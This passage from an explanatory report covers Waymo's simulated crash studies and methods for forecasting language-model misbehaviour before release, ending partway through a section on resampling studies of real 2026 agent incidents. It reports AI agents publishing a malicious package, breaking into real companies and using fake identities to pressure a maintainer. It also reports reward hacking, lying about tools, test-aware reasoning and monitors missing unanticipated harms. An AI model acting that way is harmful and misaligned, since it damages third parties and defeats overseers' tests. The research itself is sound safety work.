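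Even a small error rate in the simulation could matter. Contact followed fewer than one takeover in 1,000, so there must have been more than 27,000 takeovers. If the simulation missed a contact in one of every 1,000, the true number of contacts would be roughly double the simulated number. That error rate may be too pessimistic, since very few takeovers were related to safety.

The study provides little evidence about the rate of serious crashes. By the rule of three, 6.1 million miles without one is consistent with a rate as high as one every 2 million miles.

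### Putting the automated driver into fatal crashes

In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) used past crashes involving human drivers to study serious crashes without waiting for new ones. They identified all 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo ran driverless taxis. They obtained records for 92, including police reports, photographs, witness statements and, where available, data from the vehicles' recorders. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing that Waymo would use the reconstructions or why.

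Waymo replaced only cars and other light vehicles. It excluded crashes on roads with speed limits above 45 miles per hour and crashes where its map did not cover the vehicle's route or no longer matched the road. This left 72 crashes.

In each crash, the initiator is whoever first did something unexpected, such as running a red light, and the responder is whoever had to react. These roles do not necessarily match legal fault. The researchers replaced one vehicle at a time with the automated driver, which took the initiator's place in 52 simulations and the responder's in 39.

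The researchers shifted the timing so that the two vehicles would meet if neither reacted. Otherwise, if the human had been speeding, an automated car that started in the same place but kept to the limit would reach the junction later and miss the crash by luck. They started Waymo's car far enough back that its sensors could not yet detect the other vehicle, then let it drive normally. The other vehicle made no attempt to avoid the collision. They ran each simulation five times and kept the worst result.

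For each remaining collision between vehicles, the researchers calculated the direction of the main force and how much the impact changed each vehicle's velocity. Statistical models fitted to American crash data converted these into a probability of serious injury. For pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the models used the impact speed. The researchers took the highest probability for anyone involved as the severity of the crash.

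| Role of Waymo's car | Simulations | Collision avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit Waymo's car from behind. In the four less severe ones, another vehicle turned left across its path, and the reduction in severity varied a lot. In one case, the impact speed fell from 39 to 13 miles per hour and the risk of serious injury from 11% to 0.7%, but in another the speed fell only from 43 to 35 and the risk from 48% to 37%.

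To avoid the crashes as initiator, the software only had to refrain from repeating the human's mistake, for example by stopping at the red light or staying in its lane. It's worth confirming that it does, but the perfect score reveals little about mistakes the software itself might make. The responder role is a harder test. Even if every simulation was exactly right, 32 out of 39 gives a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 91%.

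Waymo told the public in *Replaying real life* (2021) that the car had avoided or mitigated every crash except those in which it was struck from behind. This is accurate, but it combines results from the easy role with those from the hard one.

### An attentive human for comparison

Some of the original drivers were drunk, and others may have been drowsy or distracted, so outperforming them is a low standard. In a 2022 follow-up, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's software with a model of a driver who is more consistently attentive than any real person, always "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict" (NIEON).

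Waymo's car was the responder in 36 crashes it could potentially avoid, excluding the three rear-end collisions. It avoided 20 by ordinary driving, such as slowing down early. The other 16 required an emergency manoeuvre, which the researchers defined as braking harder than about 4.9 metres per second squared or steering sharply. They used these 16 for the comparison.

The model takes over from Waymo's software when the conflict begins, at the same speed and position. Its response time is based on recordings of real drivers and depends on how quickly the danger becomes clear. It responds faster to a car that suddenly swings across the road than to one that creeps out. The model then brakes, reaching a maximum deceleration of 8.3 metres per second squared in just under 0.3 seconds. The researchers also simulated versions that swerve left or right.

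Waymo's software avoided 12 of the 16 collisions and the model avoided 10. To compare injuries, the researchers added up the probabilities of serious injury:

reduction = 1 − (Σ p_simulated / Σ p_original)

The reduction was 93% for Waymo's software and 84% for the model.

A difference of two collisions is weak evidence. The injury results are stronger evidence, because Waymo's software had the lower injury risk in all six cases where at least one of the two drivers crashed. If the two drivers were equally good, the chance of that would be 1 in 64. Waymo's software did better mainly because it responded earlier. The model had not begun to brake or steer before impact in three of its six collisions, so the result depends heavily on the response times that Waymo assigned to it.

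The comparison also leaves out how an attentive person would have driven before the conflict. In one case the original driver was travelling just below the speed limit, while the model was given Waymo's speed, exactly at the limit. The model had a slightly higher injury risk than the driver who actually crashed.

Waymo has also used the model in its release testing. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) uses the comparison with NIEON as the acceptance criterion for simulated emergencies in which the car is the responder. Waymo sets the criterion's strictness by choosing the model's response time, and allows a slower response in conflicts with vehicles than in those with pedestrians and cyclists. Scanlon and colleagues' 2026 version of the fatal-crash comparison gives the same figures as the 2022 version, so it does not test Waymo's current software.

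### Does the simulated benefit carry over to the road?

Police records leave much uncertain, but the Chandler study used only one reconstruction per crash. In the collision at 13 miles per hour, for example, braking 0.12 seconds sooner would have prevented the impact if the car approached at 39 miles per hour and braked at 8 metres per second squared. Reconstruction errors that small could also turn avoided crashes into collisions. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that the car avoided some intersection crashes only narrowly, but they reply that most results did not depend on such timing. In 72 of the 91 simulations, the car avoided the crash without any emergency manoeuvre, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single case.

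The reconstructions are still limited by missing traffic. They left out most vehicles that were not involved in the crash, so nothing on the road blocked the sensors' view. Nobody was following when Waymo's car braked, even though being hit from behind was by far the most common type of real collision for Waymo's cars in Phoenix.

Waymo also built almost everything in these tests: the driving software, the simulator, the models of human reactions and the NIEON benchmark. Using outside reconstructions and the worst of five runs gave it less room to make choices in its own favour, and in the 2022 study the researchers assumed unusually long processing delays. But these precautions would not reveal an error in the simulator, and the simulated sensors were designed to perform as real ones do on average. Waymo also considers any crash it learns of for its library of test scenarios, so engineers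 may since have tuned the software on the Chandler cases. If so, repeating the study with a newer version would provide weaker evidence.

The most serious objection is that the sample contains only crashes that humans had. Suppose human drivers have 100 fatal crashes over some distance, and an automated driver would avoid 92 of them but cause 50 of a kind that humans rarely have. It would have 58 in total, a 42% reduction, but a study of only the human crashes would show a 92% reduction.

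Scanlon and colleagues accept this limitation and point to other methods for finding such crashes, including hazard analysis and gradual release. Takeovers also help, because they come from the automated car's own driving and can include situations that might be rare in a collection of human crashes. In four of the simulated contacts in Phoenix, Waymo's car was turning right from a lane wide enough for another car to try to pass it on the inside. In the three contacts with pedestrians or cyclists, Waymo's car had stopped in a way the pedestrian or cyclist may not have expected.

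Those three contacts also show why models of human reactions may be wrong around automated cars. Simulating the other driver in Chandler with no reaction was generally cautious, since real drivers often brake or swerve. But some people may misjudge what an automated car is about to do and create conflicts that no reconstruction contains. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says that neither simulation nor real driving is enough by itself to decide whether a car is ready.

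### The record on the road

Researchers can now compare the forecasts with several years of driverless service. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), published in Fortune, reports Waymo's analysis that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) gives the difference as 841 crashes, with larger reductions for pedestrians and cyclists. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026.

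With 185 crashes, chance alone would change the rate by only about 7%. Waymo's choice of human comparison matters more. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large difference. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the results as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for humans, over about 50 million miles. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data on automated cars are much harder to sort than data on human drivers. That casts doubt on the exact percentage, but sorting errors would have to be very large to explain a threefold difference.

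The 82% on the road matches the 82% of responder crashes avoided in Chandler only by coincidence. A fairer forecast combines both roles. Waymo's car avoided 84 of the 91 simulated collisions, or 92%, somewhat better than on the road. This gap could have causes other than an overly optimistic simulation. Rear-end collisions, which the car in front can rarely prevent, make up 34% of police-reported crashes on similar American roads but only 5% of fatal ones, so injury crashes should be harder to eliminate. The cities and software versions also differ.

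The forecast about deaths is still almost untested, because at the national average rate, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over 271 million miles.

### A closed freeway

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 in California, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Six days later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that the department found "an imminent hazard to public safety" after repeated entries into work zones. A widely shared video showed a Waymo car trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas that had them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County,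 Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

Waymo says that no collisions or injuries resulted, so these incidents do not raise its injury-crash rate. Even if there had been crashes, the average might have hidden the problem. Suppose one mile in 10,000 passes through a freeway work zone, and the car's crash rate there is 100 times its usual rate. Its overall crash rate would rise by 1%. The 82% figure therefore applies to the mix of roads the cars drove, and a car can do well on that mix while handling one situation badly. A weakness in shared software can also affect many cars at once, whereas human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately.

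Neither of Waymo's early studies could have revealed this weakness. Both excluded roads with speed limits above 45 miles per hour. The Chandler study also excluded crash sites that had changed too much to match the map, for example because of construction. Freeway takeovers would have been more informative, because a safety driver would probably have steered away from the closure and the simulation could then have shown the car entering it. But a car that drives through an empty work zone passes if the test checks only for collisions, so testers would also need a rule such as "never enter a closed lane".

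## Forecasting a language model's misbehaviour from recorded conversations

Waymo's engineers worked from a few dozen reconstructed crashes, whereas a chatbot's developer has records of millions of conversations, nearly all of them harmless, and can have a new model answer the same messages. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how OpenAI uses such records to forecast how often an unreleased model will misbehave, a method called deployment simulation.

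### From recorded conversations to a forecast

Suppose model Y is in service and model X is the candidate. The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message (the prefix) and discard the rest.
2. Have X write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real service.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
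4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions, and count how often each kind occurs. The graders are also language models.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with X and compare the rates.

The forecast for a type of misbehaviour c is the share of N simulated replies that the grader flags:

r_c(X → Y) = (1/N) Σ g_c(hᵢ, xᵢ)

Here hᵢ is a prefix, xᵢ is X's reply to it, and g_c is 1 if the grader flags the reply and 0 otherwise. The arrow points from the model that writes the replies to the model whose conversations supply the prefixes.

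Step 5 shows whether the forecasts were right. It can't reveal misbehaviour that the graders miss, because the same graders produce both numbers.

### Why the replies need no weights

Deployment simulation replaces Y's recorded reply with one written by X, so it doesn't need the reweighting that off-policy evaluation applies to hospital records. The grader can judge X's reply immediately because the misbehaviour is in the reply, not in something that happens to the user later. A candidate that behaves very differently from Y is therefore no harder to evaluate than one that behaves almost the same.

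If people use the new model X differently from the old model Y, an exact calculation would weight each conversation prefix by its frequency with X divided by its frequency with Y. Nobody knows the frequency with X before release, so the method sets every weight to 1. This is reasonable for a modest upgrade, but less so for a model that attracts new kinds of work.

The simulation also stops after one reply. Suppose Y, the recorded model, refused a suspicious request and the user gave up. X, the model being tested, might answer part of it, and a real user would then ask for the rest, but the recording contains no such message. In longer conversations, Y wrote all the earlier replies, so X never has to continue from its own mistakes. Open-loop driving tests have the same limitation. However, Williams and colleagues report that simulating more turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary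 experiments.

### Four releases and 1.3 million conversations

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out enterprise accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the measured rates describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

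The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the others concern dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. For nine of the eleven harmful-content categories, they could compare the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, a set of challenging prompts taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved.

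The researchers registered their hypotheses and forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main analysis uses these new, blind forecasts. The researchers analysed releases before GPT-5.4 in retrospect.

A developer will first want to know whether each problem will become more or less common. Nine categories of misbehaviour over three upgrades give 27 changes in frequency, 13 of them by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these 13, and the challenging prompts predicted 7. Of the 14 smaller changes, the simulation predicted 8 correctly and the challenging prompts 9, little better than the 7 expected from guessing.

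The gap between 12 and 7 depends partly on one category, extremism. None of the models gave an unsafe answer to the challenging prompts on extremism, so those prompts could not show a change in any of the three upgrades. The simulation was right all three times, but its published rates correspond to only about one to three flagged replies in some 200,000 conversations. Without extremism, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the challenging prompts score 7 out of 10.

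A developer also can't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, so it is more useful to ask how often large forecast changes came true. By the published rates, the simulation forecast 12 changes of that size in these categories, and 10 of them went in the forecast direction. In one of the two misses, the simulation forecast that the rate of help with violent wrongdoing would fall by more than half from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, but it rose by about a quarter.

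### No overall gain over assuming that nothing changes

The simplest forecast is that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. The table compares this forecast with the simulation's for six of the 20 categories, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
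| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first three rows the simulation was closer to the truth than the old rate, and in the last three it was further away. To score all 20, the researchers used the negative log-likelihood per reply:

L = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

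Here p is the forecast rate and K is the number of flagged replies among N real ones. A lower score means the forecast made the real count less surprising. The simulation scored better than the old rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The test of the registered hypothesis gave a p-value of 0.66, so the study provides no evidence that the simulation beats assuming no change.

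Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely moved between these two models, which favours the old rate as a forecast. The simulation had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. OpenAI's own summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports the advantage for large changes but not the overall result. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, an independent press account, does the same.

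The simulation scored better than the challenging prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The researchers do not count this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the prompt-based forecasts after seeing the outcomes. The correction improved those forecasts, which reduced the advantage of the researchers' own method, the simulation.

### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

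In calculator hacking, a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. This is a form of reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns reward in training but isn't what the developers wanted. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The rate had tripled, while the forecast would have led a developer to think the problem had almost disappeared.

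Calculator hacking is also the only new kind of misbehaviour that the audit in step 3 is known to catch. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and when the researchers later ran the audit on a simulation of that release, they found it. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about.

To find out why forecasts went wrong, the researchers also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. This splits the error into two factors:

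r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first factor measures the effect of using old prefixes instead of new ones, with the same model and replay software. The second measures the effect of the replay environment by comparing a replay of GPT-5.4 with the real GPT-5.4 on the same kind of conversation. These effects can offset each other, so if old prefixes raise a rate by half and the replay halves it, the forecast is only 25% too low.

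The replay environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the real service's, a problem they say they have since fixed. Developers can repair a fault in their own software, so it is less worrying than errors caused by changes in what users ask, which they can't control.

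Conversations change over time. Within a single release, misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week than between one model and the next. This suggests using the most recent conversations, although OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those weeks, which may explain some of the variation.

A developer can measure the environment error before release by simulating the model already in service. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the July safety report for that model, reports such a test on GPT-5.5. The median error was 1.2-fold for harmful content and 1.5-fold for dishonesty and similar misbehaviour. To forecast changes, OpenAI compared a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, with a simulation of GPT-5.5, so that errors common to both would cancel. It forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies,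 and that harmful replies about mental health would fall by roughly 40%.

The same report doesn't compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened, because OpenAI had changed the simulation too much since April for the comparison to be fair. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) had called the method "still experimental" and warned of sometimes significant biases. Improving the simulation between releases is sensible, but outsiders can't tell whether the forecasts are getting better unless the developer also keeps the old version running long enough to score its forecasts.

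### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

A chat reply usually depends little on outside systems. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one turn, reading files, running programs and contacting servers, and each result affects what it does next. The developer can rarely restore all those systems to their state when the conversation was recorded. Connecting an unreleased agent to the live systems would risk causing the damage that the test is meant to predict.

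Williams and colleagues used a tool simulator instead, a second language model that writes the response each call would probably have produced. They tested it on about 120,000 recorded tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. GPT-5.4 acted as the simulator, with four aids:

- the original run, so that an identical call can return the identical result and a similar call a plausible variation
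- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container where the simulator can execute commands
- a searchable database of past tool calls and their responses
- read-only access to network services, to see what a real request would probably have returned

The simulator can also use the original run to reproduce temporary faults, such as a lost connection. This matters because unexpected tool failures often lead agents to misbehave.

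To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge model the real run and the simulated one in random order and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Comparing misbehaviour rates gives better evidence than testing whether a judge can spot the simulation, because the judge may overlook errors that change the agent's behaviour. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks, the simulated rates were close to the real ones, just about within the margin of error. But the original run is especially helpful in this case, because the same model tends to make similar calls. Williams and colleagues note that the original run helps less when the new model takes a different path. A new model that has started to misbehave is likely to take one.

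The average can also hide poor realism in the runs that matter most. In the GPT-5.5 tests, graders gave 0.01% of runs the second-highest severity rating, for acts such as deleting cloud data without asking. The simulator could be unconvincing in all of those runs without visibly changing the judge's average score.

The graders have a similar weakness with new kinds of misbehaviour. On 21 real transcripts that staff had rated severe, OpenAI's monitor gave the same rating 97.6% of the time. When OpenAI removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions, to simulate misbehaviour nobody had anticipated, the monitor rated fewer than half of the severe cases as severe. It still gave 95% of them at least the next rating down, but human reviewers at the time mainly read cases rated severe.

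### Replaying recorded tool results exactly

A simulator's results are invented and may differ from run to run. Exact replay is simpler and more reliable for testing a repair to the software around a model. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that records every point where an agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. On replay, the developer runs new code at some of these points and uses the recorded results at the others.

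In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to sell about $1,000 worth of shares. The trading tool reads the amount as a number of shares and sells 1,000 of them, worth about $190,000. To test a fix, Chronicle supplies the model's recorded order and runs the new trading tool on it. The test passes if the tool blocks the sale. A test that also replayed the tool's recorded result would show the bad sale whatever the new code did.

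Chawla and Koul tried this on six small incidents, including a wrong refund and a deleted production file. In all six, the test failed with the faulty code and passed with both the repaired code and a harmless edit. They then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools. The test detected 51 of these, and none of the changes it missed would have let the recorded harmful action through. But each recording tests only one input, and 110 of the missed changes had no effect on the recorded case, so a different request might have exposed them.

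Exact replay is much less suited to a new model. Chronicle returns a tool's recorded results in order, so the third call gets the third result, and it stops with an error if the number of calls differs from the recording. A new model that opens one extra file therefore ends the test. If the model opens a different file but makes the same number of calls, it receives the wrong contents, and the count alone does not reveal the mismatch. Chawla and Koul replaced the language model with fixed responses in all six incidents, so their results show that the replay mechanism works, but not whether it would work with a model whose responses vary.

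A tool simulator can return results for calls that nobody recorded, but those results are sometimes wrong. Simulated and recorded results can be combined, as in the first of OpenAI's four aids, which reuses recorded results when the calls match. Testers can also edit the transcript itself to see how the agent responds when the facts of an incident change.

### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

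Agents may behave better when they recognise a test. Williams and colleagues therefore had separate copies of GPT-5.2 classify complete conversations as tests or real use. The copies classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For standard evaluations, including coding benchmarks and tests for scheming, the figure was 98.9% to 100%. The copies seemed to identify most of these from obvious cues, such as exam-style questions.

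A model that can recognize a simulated conversation when asked may not think about the matter while working, so the researchers also searched the models' written reasoning for thoughts about how someone might grade or monitor them. Such thoughts appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones, compared with 62% of the scheming tests and 76% of the reward hacking tests.

The results for coding agents are less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 internal Codex tasks. The candidate model, GPT-6 Astra, showed awareness of being in a test in its reasoning in 9.6% of simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure was 0.76% in the original recordings, which came from several models. The judge mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time, slightly less often than in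 the earlier study.

In the simulation, graders flagged 34 of Astra's runs as severe, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That difference is too large to be chance, but Astra might have behaved better because it more often suspected a test. When OpenAI kept only the tasks where neither model had expressed suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags, so expressed suspicion is unlikely to explain the difference. Suspicion that Astra never wrote down could still explain it, and according to the same report, Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

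OpenAI regards the judge's 42.6% as better evidence about realism than the 0.76% baseline, because the baseline mixes models. But GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra faced the same tasks, so the gap between 2.8% and 9.6% shows that a simulation can seem more realistic to one model than to another.

There is some evidence that simulated coding tasks predict real behaviour. The simulation for GPT-5.6 Sol forecast more severe misbehaviour than with GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when its employees began using the model. The comparison covers only internal use, and OpenAI warns that outside customers may give its agents different work.

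### Public conversations for outside auditors

Only OpenAI can sample ChatGPT's traffic, so the researchers tried WildChat as an alternative for outsiders. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, from users who received free access to older models in return for sharing their chats. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

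Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. They also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but not reliable enough for choosing between similar models. Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which the graders use to detect dishonesty. Without it, the average error for the dishonesty categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

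Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. About 95% of forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Using WildChat conversations also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a similar rate to the real one, although the conversations were originally with much older models.

Forecasts based on WildChat conversations had errors about 37 times larger in six categories of misbehaviour linked to agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, than in the other categories. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting, so the sample contains little that resembles an agent's work. An auditor could use WildChat to look for common problems in a chatbot, but would need different data for a coding agent.

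Public data allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to flag replies as misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes conversations. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

The agreement is surprising, because WildChat contains mostly ordinary requests. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that a model's ordinary behaviour may predict its behaviour when the stakes are high, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as overconfidence. The second explanation would make the agreement much less useful as evidence about serious risks. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI models. Replacing the judge with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but this doesn't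 rule out the bias, because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

### Failures too rare for the sample

In these experiments, OpenAI could not expect to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing at least one case, while a service that handles 100 million conversations a day would have about ten cases in that time.

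Williams and colleagues suggest applying importance sampling to the prefixes. Another option is to extrapolate, as *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) does. It measures how likely each prompt is to produce a given behaviour, then uses the trend among the riskiest prompts in a small sample to predict the highest probability in a much larger one. Its forecasts for 90,000 prompts, based on 900, were typically within a factor of ten. The method assumes that the trend continues, so it would miss a failure that depends on something absent from the small sample.

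A larger sample of old conversations also cannot show what a model will do with abilities or tools that its predecessors lacked. Users had no reason to give earlier models tasks that take days, so the recordings contain few such requests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks had revealed new kinds of failure that its pre-release tests had missed. The company paused access and built new tests from those failures.

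## Replaying a language model agent's incident with the facts changed

After an agent causes an incident, its developer usually has a complete record of the agent's instructions, tool results and written reasoning. The developer can cut this transcript just before the harmful decision, change a fact, and run the model again from that point. This method is called resampling. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) both used it to investigate attacks by AI agents on real people and companies in 2026.

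### The 2026 incidents

The attacks happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of data. To measure what the models could do, the testers had switched off the filters that block cyberattacks in released models.

In *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in exercises that an outside partner had built. According to the prompts, the agent had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which people install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems, probably all security companies' scanners, installed it. One leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

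The other three incidents involved different Claude models. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model and an early version of Opus 4.6 each lost contact with its target and broke into outsiders' systems.

The UK case happened in July 2026, when AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Faulty instructions had made some exercises seem impossible to solve within the rules, but agents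 also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorised actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. Anthropic called the use of false identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered the case about as serious as the PyPI incident, although Mythos 5 had tried permitted methods first.

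In July, Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly wrote that the internet they had reached was a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in September. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each tool result from the PyPI incident in isolation, they judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised signs of the real internet at only 1% of its actions. The model's stated belief was therefore poor evidence of why it attacked, and resampling offered a more direct test.

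### How the experiments work

A typical experiment has five steps:

1. Cut the transcript just before the decision of interest. Call the remaining part h.
2. Make a copy, h′, that differs in one fact. For example, a tool result may now include a genuine security certificate.
3. Run the model many times from h and many times from h′. A tool simulator invents the results of its actions, so nothing reaches the internet.
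4. Have another model, the grader, mark whether each run contains the harmful action A.
5. Compare the two rates:

Δ = P(A | h′) − P(A | h)

The unedited reruns are essential because the incident is only one sample of what the model might have done. When Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to its PyPI plan, the model acted against the original targets in only about 45% of unedited reruns. If an investigator tried an edit, saw the same 45%, and compared it with the original run, they might conclude that the edit had prevented more than half of the attacks, even though it had changed nothing.

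### Signs of reality and clear instructions

At that point in the transcript, Anthropic added signs that Mythos 5 was dealing with real systems. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the rate of harmful actions stayed near 45%. At an earlier point, before the model had done anything harmful, the rate of harmful actions was between 74% and 89% whatever evidence the model saw.

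If the model attacked only because it thought the target was simulated, doubting that should have reduced the attacks. But writing that a target might be real is a weak form of doubt. When asked afterwards whether its actions might affect real people or systems, the model acknowledged this in 17% of answers with the added evidence and 10% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment shows that expressed doubt was not enough to stop the model, but not what the model would do if it were certain the target was real.

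Anthropic tested that by adding a line to a tool result stating that the server was live on the public internet. With that line added, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

The researchers also reminded the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The reminder's effect depended on how recently it had appeared.

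| Model turns between the reminder and the decision | Runs that stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The same kind of experiment gave a different explanation for Opus 4.7, which had written during the incident that its target was real. In unedited reruns, it accessed the real company's system 69% of the time. Adding a domain registration record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed the rate, which was 67%. A notice on the system that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and most of the runs that still accessed the system only read data. A direct note from the operator cut the rate to zero. Opus 4.7 was therefore sensitive to whether it had permission, and making the target look more real would have done little to prevent a repeat.

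### Editing the agent's own notes

A long task produces more text than a model can process at once, so the software has the agent summarise its work from time to time and continue from the summary. For AISI's report on the UK case, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited one of these summaries, from the moment when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code.

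The researchers prepared 16 edits. Some removed details that the model had misread as signs of a simulation. Others stated that the maintainer had no connection to the exercise, that the attack would affect real people, or that the maintainer was not an authorised target. They ran the model 25 times with no edits, 25 times with two, and so on up to 16, and limited each run to 50 turns. In separate runs, they asked the model about the attack instead of letting it continue.

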